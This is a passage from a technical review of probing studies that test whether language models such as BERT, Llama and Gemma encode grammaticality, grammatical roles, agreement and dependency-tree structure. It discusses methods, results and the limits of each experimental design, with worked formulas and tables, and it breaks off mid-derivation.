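"The actor won the battle" is as grammatical as "The actor won the award" but less plausible. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on three collections of such pairs, with 2,430 sentences in all. The probes separated plausible from implausible sentences much less well than probability did, although they had done better than probability on grammar. If the probe score were just an order-preserving rescaling of probability, it would have the same AUC as probability on every test, so it could not produce this reversal. The probes' weak performance on plausibility also counts against the explanation that they detect local surprise, since "battle" is an unexpected word too. The probes may still be somewhat sensitive to plausibility, because they can do worse than probability without being at chance.

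Li and Kim tried to measure the remaining overlap by fitting probes to grammatical contrasts and testing them on contrasts in properties such as truth, plausibility and ease of imagining, then doing the reverse. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of cases in one direction and 11.5% in the other, compared with 55.9% between grammatical datasets. Most of the successes involved a few of the non-grammatical datasets, so there is some overlap, but it is limited.

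They also used SCaMP, a set of grammatical contrasts with a plausible and an implausible version of each. In the implausible version, every sentence, grammatical or not, has a verb with unsuitable nouns. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost an average of only 1.06 points of accuracy on the implausible ones, and 90.2% of the probes that succeeded on plausible sentences also succeeded on implausible ones. A probe for general oddness should have rejected all the implausible sentences.

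Finally, the researchers removed the non-grammatical signal from the probes. If $\theta$ is the direction of a grammaticality probe and $\phi$ is the direction of a probe for another property, the adjusted direction is

$$\theta_\phi=\theta-\frac{\theta^{\top}\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert^{2}}\,\phi$$

This subtracts the part of $\theta$ that lies along $\phi$. For $\theta=(2,1)$ and $\phi=(0,3)$, it leaves $(2,0)$. The adjusted probes did about as well as the originals, whether $\phi$ was the average direction for all the non-grammatical datasets or the single direction most similar to $\theta$. As a check on the method, Li and Kim also subtracted the average direction of 26 other grammaticality probes, and accuracy fell to chance. The method removes only one direction at a time, so the probes could still be using a mixture of several non-grammatical signals. Given the subtraction and SCaMP results,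 plausibility is a poor explanation for most of the transfer.

### From English to other languages

Wang and colleagues also tested their English-trained probes on sentences in six other languages, without further training. The table gives AUC for the two larger models in this test:

| Test language | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.1 8B, probability | Gemma 2 9B, probe | Gemma 2 9B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
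| Swedish | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Italian | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Russian | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Japanese | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The probe did best on Swedish, which is closely related to English. Dutch is also closely related to English, but the probe did little better on it than on Japanese with either model. Each language has its own benchmark with its own kinds of error, so the ranking may reflect differences between the benchmarks as much as differences between the languages. On minimal pairs, probability scored higher than the probe on Dutch in all four models tested (0.86 to 0.84 on Gemma 2 9B), but the probe scored higher on Chinese (0.75 to 0.62 on the same model).

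Probes trained on the other languages transferred less well than the English-trained probe. On Llama 3.2 1B, their AUC on languages other than their own was between 0.49 and 0.60, compared with 0.57 to 0.68 for the English probe. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's hidden states are organised mainly around English, which dominates its training text. But the probes also differed in their training data. The English probe learned from tens of thousands of randomly damaged sentences, while the others learned from benchmarks of carefully chosen errors, most of them much smaller. Training every probe on damaged text in its own language would separate the two explanations. It would also show how high a probe can score when trained on the language it is tested on. Without that ceiling, a transfer score such as 0.58 on Russian is hard to interpret.

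Li and Kim first measured performance within each language. In two Llama models, which were trained on multilingual text, probes trained on English succeeded about as often as probes trained on the test language. In Qwen3-4B and a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the English-trained probes succeeded much less often. Some models therefore have a grammaticality code that works across languages, but this is not true of models in general.

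### How broad transfer and falling accuracy fit together

A small extension of the earlier model of hidden states can reproduce both of Li and Kim's findings. In that model, each construction has a shared code $a$ of length 1 and a specific code of length 2. Now suppose the specific code consists of a part $p$, of length 1, that all constructions of the same phenomenon share, and a part $c$, of length $\sqrt3$, that belongs to one construction alone. If all these parts are perpendicular to one another, a mass-mean probe trained on one construction has the following accuracies:

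| Test set | Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same construction | $\Phi\big(\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert p\rVert^2+\lVert c\rVert^2}\big)$ | 0.99 |
| Same phenomenon, another construction | $\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert p\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert p\rVert^2+\lVert c\rVert^2}}\right)$ | 0.81 |
| Another phenomenon | $\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert p\rVert^2+\lVert c\rVert^2}}\right)$ | 0.67 |

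Accuracy is 14 points lower when probes are transferred between constructions of different phenomena than between constructions of the same phenomenon. But all three accuracies are well above 0.55, so every cell of the transfer matrix would count as a success. The success rate would still be 100% without the within-phenomenon cells. It shows that some shared signal is present, but the drop in accuracy shows that this signal is only part of what each probe uses.

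The model overstates success for most real language models, since on average 44% of Li and Kim's cells were not successes. Some contrasts were hard to detect in nearly every language model. When a probe fails to transfer to one of these contrasts, the shared direction may be absent, or a mass-mean probe may be unable to detect the contrast even after training on it. The target ceilings on the diagonal can help distinguish these cases.

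## Grammatical-role and agreement probes trained on natural text

Researchers can also train probes on sentences from essays, encyclopedias and other real text. These sentences vary far more than templated ones, so a probe is less likely to succeed by relying on the quirks of one sentence pattern. But the researcher no longer controls which cues occur together. Test sentences from a different source may differ from the training text in vocabulary, length, topic and constructions at once.

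### Sorting natural sentences by difficulty

Because most nouns in natural text have the role their meaning suggests, average accuracy can hide failures on the rest. If 10% of nouns have unexpected roles, a probe that correctly classifies only 30% of them but 95% of the others still has an average accuracy of 88.5%.

Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) identified hard cases automatically in their study of BERT and GPT-2. They trained a probe on each model's initial word vectors, which contain no information about context or position, and counted a noun as typical if this probe leaned towards its true role. They also swapped the subjects and objects of natural sentences. The main probes on higher layers classified nouns accurately in both the original and the swapped sentences, even though each pair contained the same words.

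The researchers then trained and tested probes on sentences in which they had moved each word by at most two places. This shuffling preserves a noun's rough position, but accuracy on the atypical nouns fell close to chance, so rough position cannot explain the success on normal sentences. In a short clause, however, moving words two places can put the object before the subject, so the shuffling may sometimes have removed the position cue too.

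### Intransitive subjects in 24 languages

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) tested probes of multilingual BERT on a category of noun absent from the probes' training data. They took sentences from treebanks, which are collections of text annotated with grammatical relations. For each of 24 languages, they trained small neural networks as probes to distinguish 1,012 subjects of transitive verbs from 1,012 objects, leaving out pronouns and the subjects of passives. They then applied the probes to intransitive subjects, such as "lawyer" in "The lawyer laughed".

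Languages differ in how they mark these nouns. In nominative alignment, an intransitive subject has the same form as a transitive subject. In ergative alignment, it has the same form as an object. English pronouns are nominative, and the last row of the table shows how they would look if they were ergative:

| Alignment | Transitive subject and object | Intransitive subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nominative | She saw him. He saw her. | She laughed. |
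| Ergative | She saw him. He saw her. | Her laughed. |

The transitive sentences are the same in both rows, so training only on transitive sentences gives the classifier no evidence of how the language treats intransitive subjects. Basque is ergative, while Hindi and Urdu are split-ergative, meaning they use the ergative pattern in only part of their grammar.

Accuracy on transitive subjects and objects was highest in layers 7 to 10, where it exceeded 90% for most of the languages. The classifiers labelled most intransitive subjects as subjects, though less consistently than transitive ones. The difference was largest for Basque, Hindi and Urdu. Even in those languages, the classifiers did not follow a fully ergative pattern, which would have meant labelling nearly all intransitive subjects as objects. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that the many nominative languages in the model's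 training text biased its hidden states.

### Interpreting a test with no right answer

The classifiers had only two labels, transitive subject and object, and an intransitive subject is neither. Its meaning doesn't determine which label fits better, because the subject acts in "The chef cooked" but is acted on in "The soup cooked". *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle" (2023)*, a study of how language models handle agents, uses this ambiguity in English intransitives and contrasts it with transitive sentences, where the roles are fixed.

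Without correct labels there is no accuracy, target ceiling or target gap. The result is the pattern of decisions, and it means something only in comparison with other categories and languages. Let $a$, $i$ and $o$ be the shares of transitive subjects, intransitive subjects and objects that a classifier labels as subjects. One possible summary is

$$\text{relative position}=\frac{i-o}{a-o}$$

The relative position equals 1 if the classifier treats intransitive subjects like transitive ones, and 0 if it treats them like objects. With invented shares of 0.95 for transitive subjects, 0.80 for intransitive subjects and 0.08 for objects, it is 0.83. With 0.90, 0.55 and 0.12, it is 0.55.

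The ranking of the languages is unlikely to be due to chance. If alignment made no difference, the probability that these three of the 24 languages would show the three largest differences would be 1 in 2,024, or 1 in 253 if Hindi and Urdu, which are closely related, count as one language. But Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, also came out low when the researchers compared the odds of a "subject" label for intransitive subjects and objects.

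The comparison has other weaknesses. A treebank with many verbs like "fall" and "freeze" has fewer agents among its intransitive subjects. The annotations count a verb as intransitive whenever the sentence contains no object, so in languages that often omit objects, some subjects labelled intransitive may actually be transitive. In Basque, the classifier could have learned to recognise case endings, since intransitive subjects have the same ending as objects.

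### From one language to another

Testing the classifiers on other languages avoids some of these problems. At layer 10, classifiers trained on one language distinguished transitive subjects from objects in another with an average accuracy of 82.61%, and accuracy exceeded 90% for some pairs of languages. Accuracy within a language was not exceptionally high by comparison.

This suggests that the model encodes roles in similar ways across languages. But the classifiers may rely partly on meaning. In many languages, nouns for people and animals are more often subjects than objects, and a classifier that had learned only this tendency would also transfer. The 82.61% is an average over all nouns, so it doesn't show how the classifiers did on nouns in unexpected roles.

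The cross-language test compares different classifiers on the same intransitive subjects. Classifiers trained on an ergative language (Basque, Hindi or Urdu) were more likely to label another language's intransitive subjects as objects. In a regression, the source language's alignment changed the probability by 0.11 (p < 0.05). Differences in verbs and annotation between test languages cannot explain this result, because they affect every classifier equally. English nouns also lack the case endings that a classifier trained on Basque might have learned. But there are only three ergative source languages, two of them closely related, and Papadimitriou and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results noisy.

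Two recent studies are relevant to these conclusions, though neither repeats the experiment. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden-state changes that affect number agreement and other constructions in one language also affect them in other languages, significantly more than controls do. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trains models on grammars that differ in alignment. The models generally learned to mark transitive subjects in both nominative and ergative grammars, with average accuracy of 93.2% for nominative grammars and higher for ergative ones. Probing models like these would show whether the weak ergative pattern in multilingual BERT came from its mostly nominative training text.

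### Passives, animacy and case

Passive subjects, such as "lawyer" in "The lawyer was chased by a cat", can show whether a classifier responds to subjecthood or agenthood. The classifiers did not consistently label them as either subjects or objects, even at a layer where they separated ordinary subjects from objects well.

Among nouns with the same role, animacy also raised the probes' predicted probability of "subject" by about 0.16. Nominative or ergative case raised it by about 0.15. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the model represents subjecthood as a matter of degree that depends partly on meaning, as some linguists have proposed for human languages.

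Separate codes for role and animacy could produce the same result. In the earlier model of a noun's hidden state, $h=s\,a+q\,b$, keep $s$ for role but let $q$ be $+1$ for animate nouns and $-1$ for inanimate ones, with $a$ and $b$ perpendicular. If $q$ averages $r$ among the subjects in the training text and $-r$ among the objects, a mass-mean probe has the direction $\theta=2(a+r\,b)$, and a noun's score is

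$$\theta^{\top}h=2\left(s\lVert a\rVert^2+r\,q\lVert b\rVert^2\right)$$

Animate nouns then score higher in every role, even though the hidden states encode role and animacy separately. The classifiers in the study were neural networks, but both cues were useful to them for the same reason. Training on equal numbers of animate and inanimate nouns in each role would make $r$ zero and help distinguish the two explanations.

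### Learning from real agreement errors

Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, trained linear probes to pick out the wrong verb in sentences like "The train are a good option for long trips". They used 1,936 sentences from essays by learners of English, and five samples of the same size from corrections to Wikipedia. Every sentence contained an agreement error, and the researchers corrected all other mistakes. They tested the probes on minimal pairs designed by the linguists Marvin and Linzen.

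The probes labelled every word, most of which were correct, so the researchers scored them with $F_1$ instead of accuracy. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged words that are errors, recall $R$ is the share of errors flagged, and

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Flagging every verb gives perfect recall. Half the test sentences contain an error, so if each sentence has one verb, precision is 1/2 and $F_1$ is 0.67. If each has two verbs, precision is 1/4 and $F_1$ is 0.40. Over the whole test set, this baseline scores 0.43. These are the scores at each model's best layer:

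| Model | Trained on learner essays | Trained on Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| XLNet, bidirectional | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| XLNet, left to right | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

ELECTRA had an advantage because it was pretrained to detect replaced words. The BERT and ELECTRA probes averaged only 0.04 on other types of error, so they were not simply detecting errors in general.

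GPT-2's poor result may partly reflect the scoring, because $F_1$, like accuracy, depends on a threshold. The result also doesn't hold for left-to-right models in general, since Li and Kim found that grammaticality probes transferred in more recent ones, as did Wang and colleagues.

RoBERTa's probes did well on simple sentences but worse on three other constructions, especially after training on Wikipedia:

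| Construction | Example of an error | RoBERTa probe |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laugh. | $F_1$ of at least 0.90 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smile. | Lower |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smiles. | Lower |
| Within an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents loves swims. | Lower |

BERT's final layer did well on most constructions, but its scores also depended on the training source. The distance between subject and verb doesn't explain RoBERTa's failures, because "loves" comes immediately after its subject, "parents".

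The number of verbs may explain some of the differences. Suppose a probe flags 90% of wrong verbs and 10% of correct ones in every construction. It scores 0.90 on sentences with one verb but 0.82 on sentences with two, because there are more correct verbs to flag by mistake. This could lower the scores for both kinds of relative clause, but not for prepositional phrases, since those sentences have only one verb.

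Davis and colleagues conclude that the models do not encode agreement errors robustly across constructions and text sources. The difference between training sources is weak evidence for this, because the hidden states of the test sentences are the same whichever source the probe was trained on. Wikipedia edits may be poorer training data, for example because their errors were labelled automatically. The study also lacks a target ceiling, which would be the performance of probes trained on the designed sentences.

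### Separating new verbs from new constructions

The designed sentences also used verbs that were rare in the training text. To test whether this caused the lower scores, Davis and colleagues built pairs of training sets from Wikipedia. One set in each pair could contain the 12 test verbs other than "to be", and the other contained none of them. Both kept "is" and "are", but the researchers left forms of "to be" out of the scores. They made five pairs at each of three sizes (1,936, 7,744 and 15,488 sentences) and trained probes on layers 6 to 12 of BERT.

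Both probes in a pair are tested on the same sentences, so a difference between their scores reflects the verbs in their training sets, not the difficulty of the constructions. Including the test verbs in the smallest training sets raised $F_1$ by only about 0.05, and only in layers 8 to 10. Including them in the larger sets made no difference. Unfamiliar verbs therefore explain little of BERT's trouble with the designed sentences. A shortage of training data doesn't explain it either, because larger training sets raised scores only when the test verbs were missing.

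The comparison is weaker for the rarest verbs. Eight of them appeared fewer than 30 times in the original Wikipedia samples, so removing them barely changed the training sets.

The experiment shows that new verbs have little effect, but it does not show that new constructions cause the remaining errors. Sentence length could also be a cause, since the Wikipedia training sentences averaged 24 words and most types of test sentence averaged fewer than ten. The training text probably also contained relative clauses and prepositional phrases, so these constructions were not strictly held out. To hold out a construction, a researcher could use a parser to remove sentences containing it from one training set, remove the same number of random sentences from another, train a probe on each set, and test both probes on natural examples of the construction.

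### Holding out a whole corpus

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) tests probes on entire sources of text held out from training. The probes predict a language learner's proficiency from an essay, on a five-level scale from beginner to advanced. The 6,049 essays come from nine corpora in seven languages. The study used five kinds of probe, both linear and non-linear, on seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters.

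They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a prediction by the square of its distance from the true level:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of essays at level $i$ that the probe puts at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if predictions were unrelated to the true levels. A perfect probe scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0 on average.

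| Predictor | Random split of all corpora | Held-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Essay, sentence and word length only | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The researchers report a 37.9% drop for the probes, although the two averages in the table imply 35.4%. The probes' advantage over the length-based predictor fell from 0.141 to 0.043.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan attribute the drop to cues such as topic and language. Each corpus has its own essay questions and mix of levels, so recognising the corpus helps predict the level. The Italian corpus, for instance, has only two essays above the middle level, while more than three quarters of the essays in one of the English corpora are above it. The published counts imply that predicting the rounded average level of each essay's corpus would give a kappa of 0.23 on the whole collection but zero on any single corpus, where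 the prediction would always be the same.

Part of the drop may come from the measure itself. Suppose a probe's predictions equal the true level plus random error with a variance of 0.6, and let $V$ be the variance of the true levels. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{2V}{2V+0.6}$$

For all nine corpora combined, $V$ is 1.21 and kappa is 0.80. For the Italian corpus alone, $V$ is 0.33 and kappa is 0.52. Kappa averages 0.71 over the nine corpora, which is 0.09 below the combined value, although the predictions are equally accurate on every corpus. A target gap would avoid this problem, but it requires training a probe on part of the held-out corpus.

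This test changes the source of the text but does not hold out any construction. A new corpus can differ in language, topic, learners and rating method. Levels in one corpus come from the course each student attended, while those in another come from rankings by crowdsourced judges. Even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly could fail to match a new set of ratings. The results therefore cast doubt on using such probes with new groups of learners, but they show little about whether models encode grammar the same way across constructions.

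### What each design can establish

The three designs support different conclusions:

| Held-out material | Source of the right answer | What else may differ | What the test can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intransitive subjects | None | Verbs and animacy | How a probe's treatment of a new category varies with its training language |
| Designed agreement errors | Grammar | Sentence length and text source | Whether a probe trained on real errors also works on controlled sentences |
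| A learner corpus | That corpus's raters or course levels | Language, topic and rating method | Whether a probe is usable on a new source of text |

The agreement study can also measure the effect of unfamiliar verbs because it uses paired training sets. Only the intransitive-subject test deliberately leaves a grammatical category out of the training data.

### Role and agreement probes in newer models

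High probe scores for grammatical roles and agreement in recent models often come from test data close to the probes' training data. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports near-perfect linear probes for subject and object in models including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but tests them on a random split of the same simple sentences. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trains agreement probes on an existing corpus at successive stages of training in two Pythia models. It uses the designed sentences in BLiMP to measure the models' own behaviour.

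Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used natural text to test whether small models learn semantic roles from predicting words. Their probes had to find the part of a sentence that answers a question such as "Who took a walk?" The probes' $F_1$ scores, based on overlap with the correct answer, were 36 to 45 out of 100. The same set-up scored 24 to 26 with untrained Transformer layers, so more than half of each score could be reached without training those layers. The researchers also retrained the word vectors, which makes this a less strict test than an ordinary probe.

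Denning and colleagues found much weaker results when they held out two of 12 sentence structures at a time. Accuracy was mostly below 0.6, where chance is 0.5. Their sentences allowed fewer shortcuts than natural text does, but their classifiers also had a harder task. They had to compare the roles in two sentences using one hidden state from each, while the natural-text probes of subjecthood used the noun's own hidden state.

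Accuracy also varies with the property probed. In a regression on results from 147 probing studies, Graichen and colleagues found higher accuracy for agreement (coefficient 0.11) and lower accuracy for argument structure ($-0.09$), which covers a verb's subject and objects.

A model may use different signals for agreement in different constructions. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied the 70-million-parameter Pythia model with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a short list of features. One feature promoted plural verbs only when other words separated the subject from the verb. A probe that relied on this feature would fail on simple sentences where the verb directly follows the subject.

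Their search for plural features on nouns also shows how a method can miss a shared signal. A quick search based on gradients, which estimate the effect of very small changes, found three such features in sentences like "The man in the park", but only one of them for subjects inside relative clauses. When the researchers altered the other two directly, both had a strong effect in relative clauses too.

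## Parse-tree probes applied to specially designed sentences

A parse-tree probe predicts how all the words in a sentence connect, whereas the probes described so far assign a label to a word, a sentence or an essay. Researchers train the probe on a treebank and can then apply it, unchanged, to sentences built to test one construction at a time.

### From hidden states to a tree

A dependency tree links every word except the root to its head, the word it depends on. In "Tigers often chase panthers", the root, "chase", is the head of the other three words. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the method, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food", in which "store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it, while "chef" is one link away.

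Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states encode these distances. Their structural probe multiplies each hidden state by a matrix $B$ and takes the squared distance between the results:

$$d_B(i,j)=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^{2}$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these values close to the tree distances $d_T(i,j)$. For a sentence of $n$ words, the loss is

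$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|d_T(i,j)-d_B(i,j)\big|$$

Squared distances can represent any tree exactly, given enough dimensions. Suppose each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and the two words it joins differ by one unit in that direction only. Words three links apart then differ by one unit in each of three directions, so their squared distance is 3. Unsquared distances can't represent even "Tigers often chase panthers". The three outer words would each have to be 1 from "chase" and 2 from one another, so every pair would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of "chase", which is impossible for three words.

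To turn the distances into a tree, the researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One method starts with the closest pair and keeps adding the next closest, skipping any link that would close a loop. Here are some invented distances for the four-word sentence:

| Word pair | Tree distance | Probe distance |
|---|---|---|
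| often, chase | 1 | 0.9 |
| chase, panthers | 1 | 1.0 |
| tigers, often | 2 | 1.1 |
| tigers, chase | 1 | 1.4 |
| often, panthers | 2 | 1.8 |
| tigers, panthers | 2 | 2.3 |

The first three pairs connect all four words, so they form the predicted tree. Two of its links are correct, but the third attaches "tigers" to "often" instead of "chase". The attachment score is the share of links in the correct tree that also appear in the predicted tree, here 2/3. It doesn't depend on the direction or grammatical relation of each link. Researchers also report the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which is 0.68 in this example.

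On average, a random tree recovers $2/n$ of the links in an $n$-word sentence, or 0.5 for four words and 0.1 for 20. This is too easy to beat as a baseline, because many links in real text join neighbouring words. Linking each word to the next would also score 2/3 here.

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced the polar probe, which adds the direction and type of syntactic links. For a link $e$ between two words, let $p_e$ be the difference between the transformed vectors of the head and the dependent, always subtracted in the same order. An extra loss term pushes the cosine of the angle between $p_e$ and $p_{e'}$ towards 1 if the two links have the same relation, such as subject, and towards 0 otherwise.

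### Nonsense words in familiar sentences

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) describes an early test of what these probes depend on. Maudslay and Cotterell trained the probes on ordinary English and tested them on nonsense sentences. They made these by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in treebank sentences with invented words of the same part of speech and inflection, so "The mouse chases the cats" might become "The prelm glinches the vorps". Word order, grammatical endings and the correct tree stayed the same.

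They tested the structural probe and the perceptron probe from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020). The perceptron probe also computes distances from a linear map, but it is trained directly to predict the correct spanning tree. Its attachment score fell by an average of 15.4 points across the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still scored 20.4 points more than a baseline that used only non-contextual word vectors and word positions.

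The structural probe lost much of its advantage over simple baselines on the nonsense sentences. One baseline links neighbouring words, and another always predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. Neither uses the words themselves, so their scores were the same on both test sets. With BERT, the probe's lead over the second baseline, measured by rank correlation, fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and with RoBERTa it fell from 0.074 to 0.017. With GPT-2, the probe scored 0.580 on the nonsense sentences, slightly below the 0.584 from linking neighbours.

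Every nonsense sentence has the same construction as its original, so this tests the probes on new words but not on unfamiliar constructions. It shows that their success depends partly on familiar vocabulary. The invented words are also new to the language model, so the hidden states may encode less structure than usual. Training a probe on nonsense sentences would provide the target ceiling needed to tell whether the probe or the hidden states cause the errors. Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough invented words to do this, and they drew no conclusion about how much syntax the models encode.

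Vocabulary also matters in ordinary text. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) computed a separate attachment score for each of 42 grammatical relations. Links between clauses, as in "The cookies burned because I forgot them", were among the hardest to recover. Scores were lower for relations with more diverse heads, as measured by a metric that treats words with similar meanings as partly the same. With distance held constant, each additional bit of diversity was associated with a score 8.2 points lower for BERT, and four other models showed the same pattern.

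### Distance, depth and intervening nouns

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) also changed the construction. They trained structural and polar probes on 11,827 sentences from blogs and other web text, using layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They then generated 80,000 test sentences from a small shared vocabulary and checked whether the predicted trees contained the link between subject and verb.

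| Added material | Example | What changes for the tested link | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | The mouse quickly and silently moves. | Distance | About 0.4 lower at a distance of three words |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves. | Distance and intervening nouns | Falls with each phrase |
| Centre-embedded clauses | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves. | Depth of the innermost clause ("the fox protects") | Falls with each clause |
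| Right-branching clauses | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves. | Depth | Falls with depth, then partly recovers in the last clause |

Distance had a stronger effect than depth. Within a centre-embedded sentence, the probes did better on the inner clauses than on the outer ones, because the inner subjects and verbs are closer together. In natural text, too, longer distance and greater depth lowered accuracy, while the predictability of the words had little effect. In Vigneaux and colleagues' regression on natural text, doubling the typical distance between the words in a relation was associated with a loss of about 17 points.

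One prepositional phrase was enough to make wrong trees more common than correct ones. The reason may be that the verb is next to the wrong noun. Suppose a probe's distance is the tree distance plus $w$ for each word of separation. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the verb is one link and four words from "mouse", and two links and one word from "cat". The probe attaches it to "cat" if

$$2+w<1+4w,\qquad\text{that is, if } w>\tfrac13$$

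A probe can easily end up with such a dependence on position, because most links in its training text join neighbours.

The polar probe often linked the verb to both nouns. The subject-verb score counts this as a success even though the tree is wrong, so it overstates how well the probe handles these sentences. The probe also made more errors when the intervening noun matched the subject in number. "The mouse by the cat moves" was harder than "The mouse by the cats moves", where the singular verb fits only "mouse". Changing the verb to the wrong form increased the errors further. To separate the effect of an extra noun from that of distance, one could compare "The mouse by the cat moves" with "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where the verb also comes four words after the subject.

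The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that learning the type and direction of each link makes the probe less dependent on word order. The polar probe had no advantage in the innermost centre-embedded clause. The subject and verb were adjacent there, so distances between the raw hidden states did as well as either trained probe.

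*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* had reported more encouraging results, but from only four example sentences. In these, the structural probe on BERT-large kept the subject and verb close together as the number of nouns between them grew. The newer results come from thousands of sentences, although there too BERT-large did somewhat better than the left-to-right models on prepositional phrases.

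The main omission is again the target ceiling. Diego-Simón and colleagues recommend training probes on controlled sentences but did not do so here, so the errors could come from probes trained mostly on short links, from structure that a linear map cannot recover, or from the language models. In any case, the errors are weak evidence about the models' abilities, since *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found across 32 models that probe results did not predict performance on syntactic tests.

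### The same dependency tree, a different generative analysis

Other researchers use the probe to look for structure beyond the trees it learned. They choose sentences that have the same dependency tree but different analyses in generative grammar, a family of theories whose trees have more layers than dependency trees and include silent elements.

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, compared "They wanted to annoy him" with "They seemed to annoy him". The first is a control sentence, in which "they" has a role in both the wanting and the annoying. The second is a raising sentence, in which "they" has a role only in the annoying. Many generative theories give "to annoy him" an extra layer of structure after "wanted". If hidden states reflect this layer, the probe distances from "they" to words in the lower clause should be longer in control sentences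 than in raising sentences. The distance between "annoy" and "him" should be the same in both.

Kennedy trained structural probes on newspaper text and applied them to 33,120 such sentences, using eight models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. These are the average distances:

| Word pair | Dependency distance | Control | Raising | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 | Control longer |
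| they, to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 | Control longer |
| they, him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 | Control longer |
| annoy, him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | None |

All three predicted differences were significant in the combined data. The result for "to" was much less consistent, and was significant in only two of the eight models when Kennedy analysed them separately. She knew of no syntactic theory that predicts this exception, but suggests that hidden states may capture structure differently for words with so little meaning.

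Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested 13 left-to-right models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained structural probes at every layer on web text and applied them to 1,000 sets of three questions. Their predictions rest on phases, which are parts of a sentence that, in one generative theory, the grammar completes as units. On its way to the front of the question, "what" crosses the boundaries of one, two or three phases:

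| Condition | Example | Boundaries | Distance from "what" to "him" or "he" | Distance from "him" or "he" to the lower verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | 1 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | Longer | Longer |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | 3 | Longest | Shorter |

The last column contains the unusual prediction. Chen and Chin count one dependency link between the lower subject and verb in all three conditions, but they expect words that share a completed phase to have more similar hidden states. In the finite question, "he" and "ate" share a phase that has no equivalent in the other two conditions.

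The results matched this prediction in all 13 models. Compared with the bare condition, the median change in subject-verb distance ranged from $-0.10$ to $-0.29$ for finite questions and from $+0.08$ to $+0.31$ for infinitival ones. Both changes had the predicted sign at most layers in every model. The distance from "what" to the lower subject also increased in finite questions in every model, but the smaller increase expected for infinitival questions appeared clearly in only ten models.

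### Syntax or extrapolation

A difference in probe distance between two conditions shows that their hidden states differ in some direction that $B$ preserves, but not that this direction encodes syntax. Because $B$ is trained on ordinary sentences, it may preserve non-syntactic variation in designed sentences if removing that variation would not have lowered the training loss.

Let $\Delta=B(h_i-h_j)$ in the baseline condition, and suppose the other condition adds a vector $r$ to it. The distance changes by

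$$\lVert\Delta+r\rVert^{2}-\lVert\Delta\rVert^{2}=2\,\Delta^{\top}r+\lVert r\rVert^{2}$$

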